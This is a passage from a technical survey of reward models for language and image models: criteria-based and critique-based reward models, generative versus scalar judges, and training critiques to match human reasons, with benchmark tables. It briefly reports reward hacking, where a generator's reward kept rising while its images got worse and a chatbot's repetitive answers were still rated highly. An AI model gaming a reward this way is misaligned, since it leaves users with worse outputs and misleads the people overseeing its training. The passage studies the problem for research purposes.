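The reward model is a language model with 70 billion parameters. It receives a conversation $x$, an answer $y$ and a criterion $c$, and learns to output "Yes" or "No". Its score is

$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,c).$$

The two probabilities add up to nearly 1, so a probability of 0.5 for "Yes" gives a score of 0, while 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.1 gives −2.2. The training example from the code critique consists of the user's question, the corrected code, the criterion "includes inline comments" and the target "No". If the trained model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for a well-commented program and 0.1 for an uncommented one, the first program scores 4.4 points higher.

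This is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, applied to one answer's score instead of the difference between two. A score of 2 therefore means that the answer probably satisfies the criterion, whatever the other answers are like. The score can also rank two answers that both satisfy it, since a probability of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6 and 0.9 gives 2.2. But the probability measures the model's confidence that an answer satisfies the criterion, not the degree to which it does, so a model can assign a probability near 1 to "the answer is unclear" when the answer is only slightly unclear.

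### Criteria against comparisons

Wang and colleagues used two established benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, to compare this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on people's preferences between the same pairs of answers. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and tests whether a reward model scores substance above style. According to *FastGuide* (2026), the worse answer may contain a small but decisive error, unsafe guidance or an unnecessary refusal. In the hard version, the worse answer is also more polished. JudgeBench pairs correct answers with plausible but incorrect ones.

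| Training labels and test criterion (Wang and colleagues) | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 89.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no for helpfulness only | 85.3 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many criteria, tested on "accuracy of information" | 85.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many criteria, test criterion chosen for each category | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

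The two models differ most on the hard version of RM-Bench. The comparison model scores 25 points lower there than on the easy version, probably because it relies on style, which helps it when the better answer also looks better. The model with many criteria drops only five points. This is good evidence that naming a criterion makes a reward model less dependent on spurious features, without anyone having to list those features in advance.

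The overall lead is harder to interpret because the researchers picked a criterion for each category of test question, while the comparison model was given none. Most of their choices are natural, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics, but for JudgeBench's reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to reasoning. If they tried several criteria and kept the one with the best score, 76.3 overstates the model's performance. With the same criterion for every question, the lead over the comparison model is 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters gained only 1.1 points on each benchmark, even with criteria chosen by category.

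The comparison uses the same prompts and answers for critiques and preferences, but not the same amount of human effort. Three people wrote a paragraph about every answer, and the pipeline threw away most of what they wrote. The results show that critiques can train a better reward model than preferences about the same answers, but not that collecting them is a better use of annotators' time.

Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench to test whether a reward model can follow criteria other than correctness. It contains 487 pairs and covers seven criteria, including clarity, relevance and avoiding repetition. In each pair, all three annotators agreed that one answer satisfies the criterion and the other doesn't. The model that received the criterion was right 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for the Bradley–Terry model, which didn't receive it. An answer that repeats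 itself or misses the point is usually worse overall, so a model can do well on PrincipleBench without following criteria. A harder test would use pairs in which the answer that satisfies the criterion is worse in other ways.

The researchers also trained a generative reward model, which reasons in writing before it outputs "Yes" or "No". It scored 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, then the highest score on JudgeBench's leaderboard, but only 83.8 on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason focus too much on correctness. They then trained a chatbot with this reward model, which scored each answer on a criterion taken from the critiques for that prompt. The chatbot's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5. Since the Bradley–Terry model doesn't reason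 before scoring, the criteria may account for only part of the difference between the two results.

### The benchmarks in 2026

RM-Bench was still a standard test in late 2026. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it as one of two main benchmarks, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports results on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open reward models on RM-Bench, and the best scored 82.7. RLBFF's results have held up well against that score, though the six models were much smaller than RLBFF's, with at most 14 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* also warns against directly comparing models that judge two answers side by side with models that score one answer at a time.

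Researchers now use these tests alongside newer ones. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RewardBench 2, in which the model picks the best of four answers to previously unpublished prompts. It also describes Personalized RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model follows a particular user's criteria when the answers are similar in overall quality. This addresses the main weakness of PrincipleBench.

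### More specific criteria from critiques

RLBFF reduces critiques to general words like "accuracy", while Li and colleagues keep more of the detail. They started with 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, each between two answers, that came with human critiques. They used a large language model to turn the critiques into lists of points that a good assessment of the two answers should make. They then trained a smaller model to write such a list from the prompt and answers alone, so that it could supply criteria for another 48,000 comparisons without critiques. They used the lists to grade the critiques that a generative reward model wrote during training.

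The list-writing model kept learning during this process. Suppose the reward model has written several assessments of the same two answers, and some of them pick the right winner. A good list should give those assessments higher grades. If $q_i$ is the grade of assessment $i$, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the pairs in which $i$ should rank above $j$, the list earns the reward

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \log\sigma(q_i - q_j).$$

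This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss with the sign reversed, but it trains the criteria instead of the scores. Where human critiques were available, the target ranking also took into account how well each assessment covered their points.

Averaging the results over the seven benchmarks in the study shows how much this further learning matters:

| Training of a 12-billion-parameter model (Li and colleagues) | Average accuracy |
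|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 67.4 |
| Lists used only for the comparisons with critiques | 67.4 |
| Lists used for all comparisons, list-writing model fixed | 66.7 |
| Lists used for all comparisons, list-writing model still learning | 70.3 |

Criteria learned from the critiques did not transfer well on their own. They helped only when the list-writing model could also adjust them to fit preference labels from other kinds of data, such as mathematics and creative writing. The critiques still contributed, since performance rose when a larger share of the 60,000 comparisons included them.

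Some organisations already have comments that people wrote for purposes other than training. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns criteria from comments that reviewers left in the margins of documents. A language model reads the comments, drafts a list of criteria and states when each one applies. It then uses the list to predict what the reviewer wrote about particular passages, and revises the list where the predictions were wrong. With comments from one reviewer of research proposals, the list grew from five criteria to nine. One of the new criteria is that a literature review should compare papers, not just list them.

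Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions and also graded them from 0 to 10. Across nine tasks, the average grade was 2.90 without a list of criteria, 4.66 with the first draft of the list and 4.93 with the revised list. But most of this gain came from tasks where a language model had written the comments from a hidden list of criteria. On the two tasks with human comments, grades rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. Human reviewers apparently follow their own criteria less consistently than a language model follows a list. Yoshida and colleagues used the lists to predict comments and revise drafts, not to train a reward model. Their approach preserves one person's standards, which the agreement filter in RLBFF would remove.

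A criterion can also be checked against the text under review instead of against other reviewers. *ReviewGrounder* (2026) builds a checklist for each scientific paper from its human peer reviews. Each item must rest on evidence in the paper, such as a claim or table, and be independently checkable. Under a rule like this, a fault that only one reviewer noticed could stay on the list if evidence in the paper supported it.

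### Criteria that models invent

Language models can also write criteria without any human feedback, which is much cheaper. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such criteria are, using 1,147 pairs of answers. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. They therefore could not tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked, but they also could not respond to unexpected faults, as critics can when they write critiques. Several language models then judged the pairs without criteria, with their own criteria, and with the experts' criteria.

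| Accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The models scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human criteria than with their own. Generating more criteria did not close the gap, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with just two human criteria per prompt. Depending on the method, the models' lists included only 26 to 54 per cent of the experts' criteria, and 54 to 76 per cent of the models' criteria matched none of the experts'. Some of those unmatched criteria may still be reasonable.

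One prompt asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria tested whether the calculation was correct, so they favoured an answer that assumed 3 per cent. Another prompt asked for code to convert every possible database query from one format to another, which is not realistic. The experts' criteria rewarded an answer that said so, but the model's criteria penalised it as incomplete.

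The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, which is why some models scored below chance. More recent models may also write better criteria than those in the table. But poor criteria can be worse than none. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.8 per cent on RewardBench 2 without criteria and 46.1 per cent with criteria it wrote itself. On safety questions, its accuracy fell from 71.3 to 33.6 per cent.

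### When criteria conflict

Even with the experts' criteria, the judges in RubricBench were wrong at least about 15 per cent of the time. Sometimes they recognised that an answer failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway for its good explanation. One prompt required a screenplay about a real American football player, but a judge preferred a screenplay with an invented player because it met four of the five criteria.

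RLBFF avoids this problem by scoring one criterion at a time, but a developer who wants an overall score has to combine several. Adding up the scores can rank an answer that is probably false above one that is probably accurate. Suppose one answer has a 20 per cent chance of being accurate and a 90 per cent chance of satisfying each of three style criteria. It scores −1.4 for accuracy and 2.2 for each style criterion, a total of 5.2. Another answer has a 90 per cent chance of being accurate and a 60 per cent chance of satisfying each style criterion, but its total is only 3.4.

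One solution is to rank the criteria. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, strict rules come first and broader qualities only break ties. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts the scores for different criteria on a common scale before combining them in a hierarchy, and treats critical violations separately. Under both methods, someone must decide which criteria are essential, and that can depend on the question, since a joke is a more serious fault in a eulogy than in a birthday card.

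Critiques contain some evidence about these priorities. An annotator who calls an answer "mostly helpful" despite its missing comments indicates that comments matter less than working code. With enough examples, a developer could estimate how much each criterion contributes to the overall rating and whether this differs between kinds of question. RLBFF discards the rating in the third step of its pipeline, but HelpSteer3 includes it with every critique.

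## Reward models that use a critique to produce a score

RLBFF reduces a paragraph of criticism to labels such as "accuracy: no" before training. Another approach is to keep the whole paragraph and give it to the reward model as input. A plain reward model computes a score $r(x, y)$ from a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. A critique-based model computes $r(x, y, c)$, where $c$ is a written critique of the answer. If the critique says that a program crashes on empty input, the reward model only has to learn that people dislike crashes, without finding the crash itself.

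A reward model has to score far more answers than people could comment on, so a language model must write the critiques once the system is in use. In nearly all of this research, language models also wrote the critiques used for training. The critic usually sees only the prompt and the answer, so its critique can't reveal why a particular annotator preferred one answer. The critique can only add the critic's existing knowledge and the extra computation used to write it. The experiments therefore test whether putting reasons into words helps a reward model, but provide much less evidence about whether people's own reasons help.

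### Adding a critique to the input

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used the simplest design, in which one model writes the critique and another reads it. They started with 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, one person had picked the better answer and rated how much better it was. A language model then wrote a short paragraph on the helpfulness and correctness of each answer, without seeing the other answer or the person's choice. The researchers added the paragraph to the end of the answer and minimised

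$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l) - m\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a critique in each input and a margin $m$. The margin is larger when the person rated the difference as larger, which pushes the two scores further apart.

Ye and colleagues tried six critics and three starting models. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers covering ordinary chat, hard chat questions with superficially appealing wrong answers, safety, and reasoning. Each test answer came with a critique from the same critic that wrote the model's training critiques. The table gives the average accuracy over the four categories. Of the three starting models, only Command R had already been trained on a large amount of preference data.

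| Critic (Ye and colleagues) | LLaMA-2 7B | Command 35B | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

Critiques from the best critic raised accuracy by 8 points for the weakest starting model and 11 points for the next weakest, while critiques from the worst critic lowered the weakest model's accuracy by almost 3 points. For Command R, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques made little difference, and critiques from each of the other five critics lowered accuracy.

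Poor critiques contain more false statements. An automatic check against GPT-4's critiques rated 63 per cent of the content of LLaMA-2 7B's critiques as accurate, compared with 77 per cent for Command R+. Critiques of the same answer also differ by model in what they praise or fault. For an answer listing uses for a paperclip, Command R+'s critique described the suggestions as creative and practical, LLaMA-2 7B's described them as too general, and GPT-4 Turbo's listed missing ideas, such as ejecting a SIM card.

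In early experiments, Ye and colleagues also trained on a small number of critiques written by people. They report slightly higher accuracy than with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. This is encouraging for human explanations, but the evidence is weak because they give no figures.

### How many comparisons a critique replaces

To find out how much data the critiques saved, Ye and colleagues trained plain reward models on 5,000 to 200,000 pairs, starting from the 35-billion-parameter base model. They then checked how many pairs the plain models needed to match the accuracy of a model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques.

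| Critic (Ye and colleagues) | Plain pairs needed to match 5,000 pairs with critiques | Plain pairs per pair with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or LLaMA-2 70B | about 62,000 | about 12 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | about 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The paper's main estimate, that one pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 plain pairs, comes from the last row.

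The researchers also added Command R+'s critiques to the larger datasets. Accuracy generally rose with more data, with or without critiques. The critiques helped most between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, and by 200,000 accuracy was nearly the same with and without them. On reasoning questions, the critiques added more than 10 points with the least data, but the advantage was gone by about 20,000 pairs. On the hard chat questions, they helped at every size.

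The estimate of 40 calls for some caution because an average can hide large differences between categories. The model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored only 38 per cent on ordinary chat, which is below chance, so a developer would hardly regard those pairs as a substitute for 200,000 plain ones. Training on 10,000 pairs raised accuracy on chat to about 91 per cent.

Much of the gain may also come from GPT-4 Turbo's existing knowledge, since it was evidently a much better judge than the reward model that used its critiques. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a RewardBench score of 86.0 for the same version of GPT-4 Turbo when it simply picks the better answer. The better of the two base models that read its critiques scored 68.0.

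Ye and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by having Command R+ score each answer from 0 to 10. Its accuracy on reasoning was 7 per cent, far below that of the reward models. But in many of its errors it gave both answers the same score, so this was a weak test of its knowledge.

### A model that writes its own critique

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for a separate critic. Their model keeps the output layer that produces text and gains a second one, the reward head, that produces a number. It first writes a critique, and the reward head then computes a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. Training has three steps:

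1. The model learns to imitate critiques from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-405B.
2. It writes its own critiques of all the training answers, which replace the stronger model's.
3. It trains on its own critiques with a joint loss, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with critiques in the input. The second is the negative log-probability of the critique's words, which preserves the model's ability to write critiques. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

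Ankner and colleagues write that human critiques would be ideal, but they used none. They took prompts from two public datasets and had a small Llama model write two answers to each. Llama-3.1-405B chose the better answer and wrote the critiques. The baseline was a plain reward model trained from the same starting model on the same choices.

On RewardBench, the critique model was more accurate than the baseline by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion. The reward models were also used to pick the best of 16 answers to difficult user questions, and a language model judged the chosen answers against a fixed opponent's. Critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger, so only part of the accuracy gain carried over to better answers.

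The second training step turned out to be essential. When the researchers skipped it and trained the reward head on the stronger model's critiques, most or all of the benefit disappeared:

| Difference from a plain reward model, in points (Ankner and colleagues) | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, trained on its own critiques | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| RewardBench, trained on the stronger model's critiques | −0.95 | +2.81 |
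| Best of 16, trained on its own critiques | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Best of 16, trained on the stronger model's critiques | −1.47 | −0.67 |

A reward head trained only on reliable critiques probably learns to rely on them, and so relies just as much on the weaker model's critiques in use. Training on the weaker model's critiques can teach it which kinds of remark to discount. Ye and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using the same critic in training and testing, but their reward model needs that critic for every answer it scores.

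The same problem would arise with human critiques, since people would not be available to write one for each new answer. The result suggests using human critiques to teach the model to write its own, then training the reward head on the model's critiques.

Ankner and colleagues also tried averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques of the same answer. This helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points. The gain was consistent only for answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, accuracy fell once there were more than eight critiques.

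### Checking critiques against human choices

Yu and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need a stronger model to learn from, so their system, Critic-RM, learns from critiques written by its own starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The preference data combined mostly human-labelled public datasets with synthetic pairs about mathematics and safety.

For each answer, the model writes ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. The model then either rates its critiques and keeps the best two, or merges the critiques into summaries.

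Writing benefits from several passes through varied critiques, but a reward head quickly overfits. Critic-RM therefore changes the weights during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}.$$

In the first of two passes through the data, $\lambda$ is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, $\lambda$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, so halfway through that pass the weights are 0.55 on writing and 0.45 on scoring. Keeping the weights constant or reversing the order gave worse results.

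Yu and colleagues retrained the earlier designs with the same data and starting model, and repeated the comparison with smaller amounts of data. This makes their RewardBench results the fairest comparison of the three designs:

| Share of the training data (Yu and colleagues) | Plain reward model | Critique added to input | Critique-out-Loud | Critic-RM, best critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
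| 30% | 83.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 90.5 |

With all the data, the two earlier designs beat the plain model by only about a point, much less than in their own papers. Critic-RM gained 4.1 points, or 3.2 with summarised critiques. The paper reports these gains as 3.7 to 4.7 per cent, relative to the plain model's score. Critic-RM also beat the plain model on three other sets of comparisons, usually by a few points.

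Critic-RM did better with a tenth of the data than the plain reward model did with all of it. But the untrained Llama model already scored 84.0 when asked to pick the better answer, more than the plain reward model scored after training on 10 per cent of the data. A new reward head evidently has to relearn some of what the language model already knows, while writing a critique uses that knowledge immediately. The category scores support this. With 10 per cent of the data, most of Critic-RM's lead came from safety, where it scored 90.2, the plain reward model 73.6 and the untrained Llama model 86.0.

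The filter makes the results harder to interpret because it discards human choices that conflict with the model's judgements, as well as unreliable critiques. The plain reward model also improved when Yu and colleagues removed noisy pairs from its training data, so part of Critic-RM's advantage may come from cleaner labels. The filter could also do harm where people's choices regularly reflect knowledge the model lacks, because it would remove the pairs that could correct the model.

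One of the paper's examples shows both the value and the limits of a critique. A user asks for a description of "a time when you had to make a difficult decision", and the rejected answer describes fixing a bug in an app. The plain reward model scored this answer above the preferred one, and so did Critique-out-Loud, whose critique praised the specific details. Critic-RM's critique noted that the answer described a problem, not a decision, and the model scored it 0.07, against 0.97 for the preferred answer. But the critique also objected that the account was fictional, which is equally true of the preferred answer, in which a chatbot recalls managing a construction project.

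### Working back from a choice to its reasons

There are many datasets of human choices without reasons, and a language model can try to supply the reasons afterwards. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, did this for generated and edited images. They started with 80,000 human comparisons and used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a teacher for a student with 8 billion parameters:

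1. The teacher sees the request, the images and a hint stating which image the person preferred. It explains the choice in terms of how well each image follows the request, preserves the original image, looks physically plausible and renders text, and scores each from 1 to 4.
2. The teacher reads the finished rationale without the hint and says which image is better. If its answer doesn't match the human choice, the researchers discard the rationale. About 72 per cent pass.
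3. The teacher scores each image separately, with the rationale as a guide.
4. The student learns to write the comparisons and the separate assessments without seeing the human choice.

The mathematical justification treats the rationale as a hidden variable. Let $x$ be the request and images, $y$ the human choice and $z$ the rationale. If the teacher writes rationales with distribution $q$ and the student has distribution $P$, then

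$$\log P(y\mid x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(y\mid x,z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,P(z\mid x)\big).$$

The left side measures how well the student predicts the human choice, and the right side is a lower bound on it, so training raises that bound. The first term on the right is high when the choice follows from the rationale, which the second step checks. The second term penalizes the difference between what the teacher writes knowing the choice and what the student writes without knowing it. Training the student to imitate the teacher reduces that penalty.

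A rationale can satisfy all of this without being the person's reason, or even being true. According to the published prompt, the teacher sees only the text in the second step, not the images. If a person preferred image A for its colours and the teacher wrote that image B has distorted hands, the rationale would pass even if the hands were fine. The check filters out rationales that are vague or favour the wrong image, but not those that support the right image with an invented fault.

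### What the teacher contributed

To separate the teacher's knowledge from the benefit of the method, the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text from the teacher, but without anchoring it to human choices. The table gives accuracy in predicting human preferences on three benchmarks, two of which test generation and editing separately:

| Model (Wang, Wei and colleagues) | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
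|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Student, teacher's text only | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |

RationalRewards beat the student that had only the teacher's text by 4.7 to 17.3 points. It also beat the teacher on all five tests, though by only 0.1 points on the first. A student that only copied the teacher would be unlikely to do that, so the human choices must have contributed.

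However, the ablation doesn't isolate the value of writing reasons, because the version with only the teacher's text still writes assessments before scoring. That version also lacks the human choices and the filter. A better test would train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 80,000 choices to output a score directly. The nearest comparison in the paper is with EditReward, a scorer of similar size that writes no reasons. A 7-billion-parameter version of RationalRewards scored 1.3, 6.6 and 10.0 points higher than EditReward on the three editing tests. It used 30,000 editing comparisons to EditReward's 200,000, but it also had the teacher's help.

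Wang, Wei and colleagues say they needed 10 to 20 times less data than comparable models. They used 80,000 comparisons. UnifiedReward used more than a million, which fits the claim, but EditReward used 200,000, only two and a half times as many as they did. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute part of the saving to the teacher's pretrained knowledge, so the explanations don't account for all of it. The same difficulty affects most claims about how much data explanations save.

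The strongest results came from training image generators. On a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the generator FLUX.1-dev improved from 61.0 to 70.3 with RationalRewards as the reward and to 66.5 with the teacher as the reward. It fell to 60.1 with a reward model that only outputs scores. When the researchers trained another generator, Qwen-Image, with a score-only reward model, the reward kept rising while the images got visibly worse. The researchers argue that a reward model that must justify each score is harder to exploit. That is plausible, but the reward models also differed in their training data.

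A critique can also improve an image without further training. RationalRewards can rewrite the user's request to address the faults it found, which a score alone would not identify, and the generator then makes a new image. This raised another FLUX model's score on an image-editing benchmark from 3.52 to 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.84 after reinforcement learning.

### The cost of writing before scoring

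A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, processes each answer once. A generative one must also write its text word by word, so longer text takes more computation, as *CAMEL* (2026) points out. Averaging several critiques multiplies that computation, yet Critic-RM gained only half a point, from 90.5 to 91.0, when it wrote 32 critiques per answer instead of one. RationalRewards takes about 0.4 seconds to assess an image and suggest a better request. In its reinforcement learning runs, 8 of the 16 processors ran only the reward model.

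The reward model needs even more computation if it has to compare answers in pairs. Reinforcement learning often samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and comparing all $m$ of them takes $m(m-1)/2$ written judgements, or 120 for 16 answers. *RRC* (2026) reduces the number by comparing each answer with a few fixed reference answers, so four references would require 64 judgements. *IRPM* (2026) describes other ways to make fewer comparisons, such as a knockout tournament, and trains a generative model to score answers one at a time.

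Another option is to reason in writing only when a quick judgement is uncertain. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) runs the model five times in parallel and decides whether to reason at greater length based on how far the results agree. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) trains a single model to first name the better of two answers in one word. The model then reasons in writing if the probabilities of the two verdicts are close and too much probability has gone to words that are not verdicts. This reduced the amount of text by 22.5 per cent on average with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 39 per cent on RewardBench but only 6 per cent on the harder JudgeBench, so the method cuts little text where most cases are difficult.

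### Generative and scalar reward models in 2026

The results of Wu and colleagues are also a fairly clean test of whether a model judges better after writing out its reasoning, because the same model can judge with or without doing so. They trained the model on 20,000 human or AI preference labels, with no critiques. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. By comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong scalar model with the same architecture and size, learned from 20 million annotations.

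| 8-billion-parameter model (Wu and colleagues) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Verdict after reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

Written reasoning added 6.6 points on average. The scalar model came within a point of that result and led on two of the three benchmarks, but it needed a thousand times as many labels. A developer with plenty of preference data and limited compute therefore still has good reason to choose a scalar model.

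Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Think Twice* (2025) found that scalar models did best on RewardBench and reasoning models did best on RM-Bench, while small reasoning models scored below even weak scalar ones. That last finding already seems out of date, since Wu and colleagues' model did well with only 8 billion parameters. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements of long answers, most of the top models were scalar, but generative models did better on mathematical reasoning. The scores from 2024 also look less impressive now. All three of the early critique designs used the original RewardBench, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that models score much lower on its new questions.

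*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) keeps the approach of writing a critique and then computing a score from it, and trains the writer and the scorer together. The writer is rewarded for text that helps the scorer predict people's choices. The resulting model matched or beat scalar and generative models several times its size on RM-Bench and a test of correctness. Training requires no critiques from a teacher, but the objective does not make the text resemble the reasons people would give.

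Benchmark accuracy may not be the best guide to which kind of reward model to use in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges did better on fixed benchmarks, but when the researchers used both kinds to train language models, the immediate judges produced the better model in seven of eight settings. The average lead at the best point in training was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67 per cent in head-to-head comparisons. Models trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, losing 130 points compared with 60 for models trained with immediate judges.

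A learned model rather than people decided those head-to-head comparisons, and it may have its own weaknesses. In one setting, 94 per cent of the answers from the model trained with an immediate judge began with the same line, yet they still received high ratings. The researchers did not establish why the reasoning judges did worse, but they note that training rewarded those judges only for the final verdict and did not check the steps leading to it. A judge can reach the right verdict with a bad critique, and one way to correct that is to compare its critiques with what people wrote.

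## Training a reward model to give the reasons people gave

Developers usually reward a generative reward model only for naming the better of two answers, so a model that guesses at random earns the reward half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RM-NLHF, a method that adds a bonus for critiques that make the same main points as the people who judged the answers.

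In one example, a reward model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model chooses the right answer for its structure and describes both as factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other answer because it got the history wrong. Training on verdicts alone gives the model's critique full reward, so the model learns to keep judging by structure.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

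To find out how common this is, Wang, Wang and colleagues ran several models on the validation set of HelpSteer3, the dataset of human critiques that RLBFF also uses. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each model's critiques with the human ones, and counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one.

| Model | Flawed critiques, share of correct verdicts | Accuracy of verdicts | Right verdict with flawed critique, share of all verdicts |
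|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% | 82.1% | about 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% | 80.4% | about 27% |
| RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model | 44.2% | 65.0% | about 29% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The paper's introduction reports the problem in 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts, but that range fits the share of all verdicts better.

On a set of mathematics problems, the same models almost never reached the right answer through an invalid solution. The difference comes from the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 60 problems in 100, always gets those right, and guesses on the other 40. With two options, it guesses 20 correctly, so a quarter of its 80 correct verdicts are guesses. If a guess has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, as it might in mathematics, guesses make up less than 1 per cent of its correct answers.

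"Flawed" means only that the critique did not match what people wrote, and the rate depends heavily on how it is measured. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 12.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, less than half the figure in the table. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the human reviews of each pair into one reference, then checked whether the model's critique identified the deciding factors.

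Lai and colleagues tested whether poor reasons make a reward model less useful even when its verdicts are right. They compared two reward models that were equally accurate on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the first gave flawed critiques for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts and the second for 40 per cent. When they used each to train the same chatbot, the rewards rose both times. But the chatbot trained with the first model got much worse on other tests, while the one trained with the second improved. The two reward models also differed in other ways, so this result is suggestive at best.

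Training on verdicts alone can also make the critiques worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human critiques into separate reasons and measured the share that a model also gave. Training on verdicts lowered this share from 25.1 to 21.1 per cent. The proportion of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* found a similar decline in a model whose verdicts were becoming more accurate. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the rate of flawed critiques rose on all three benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose slightly on two benchmarks and fell slightly on the third, HelpSteer3.

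### The bonus for matching a human critique

RM-NLHF grades a critique in four steps, all carried out by a smaller language model, GPT-5 mini:

1. It lists the core arguments in the human critique, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the person found a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, only that error counts.
2. It lists the core arguments in the model's critique.
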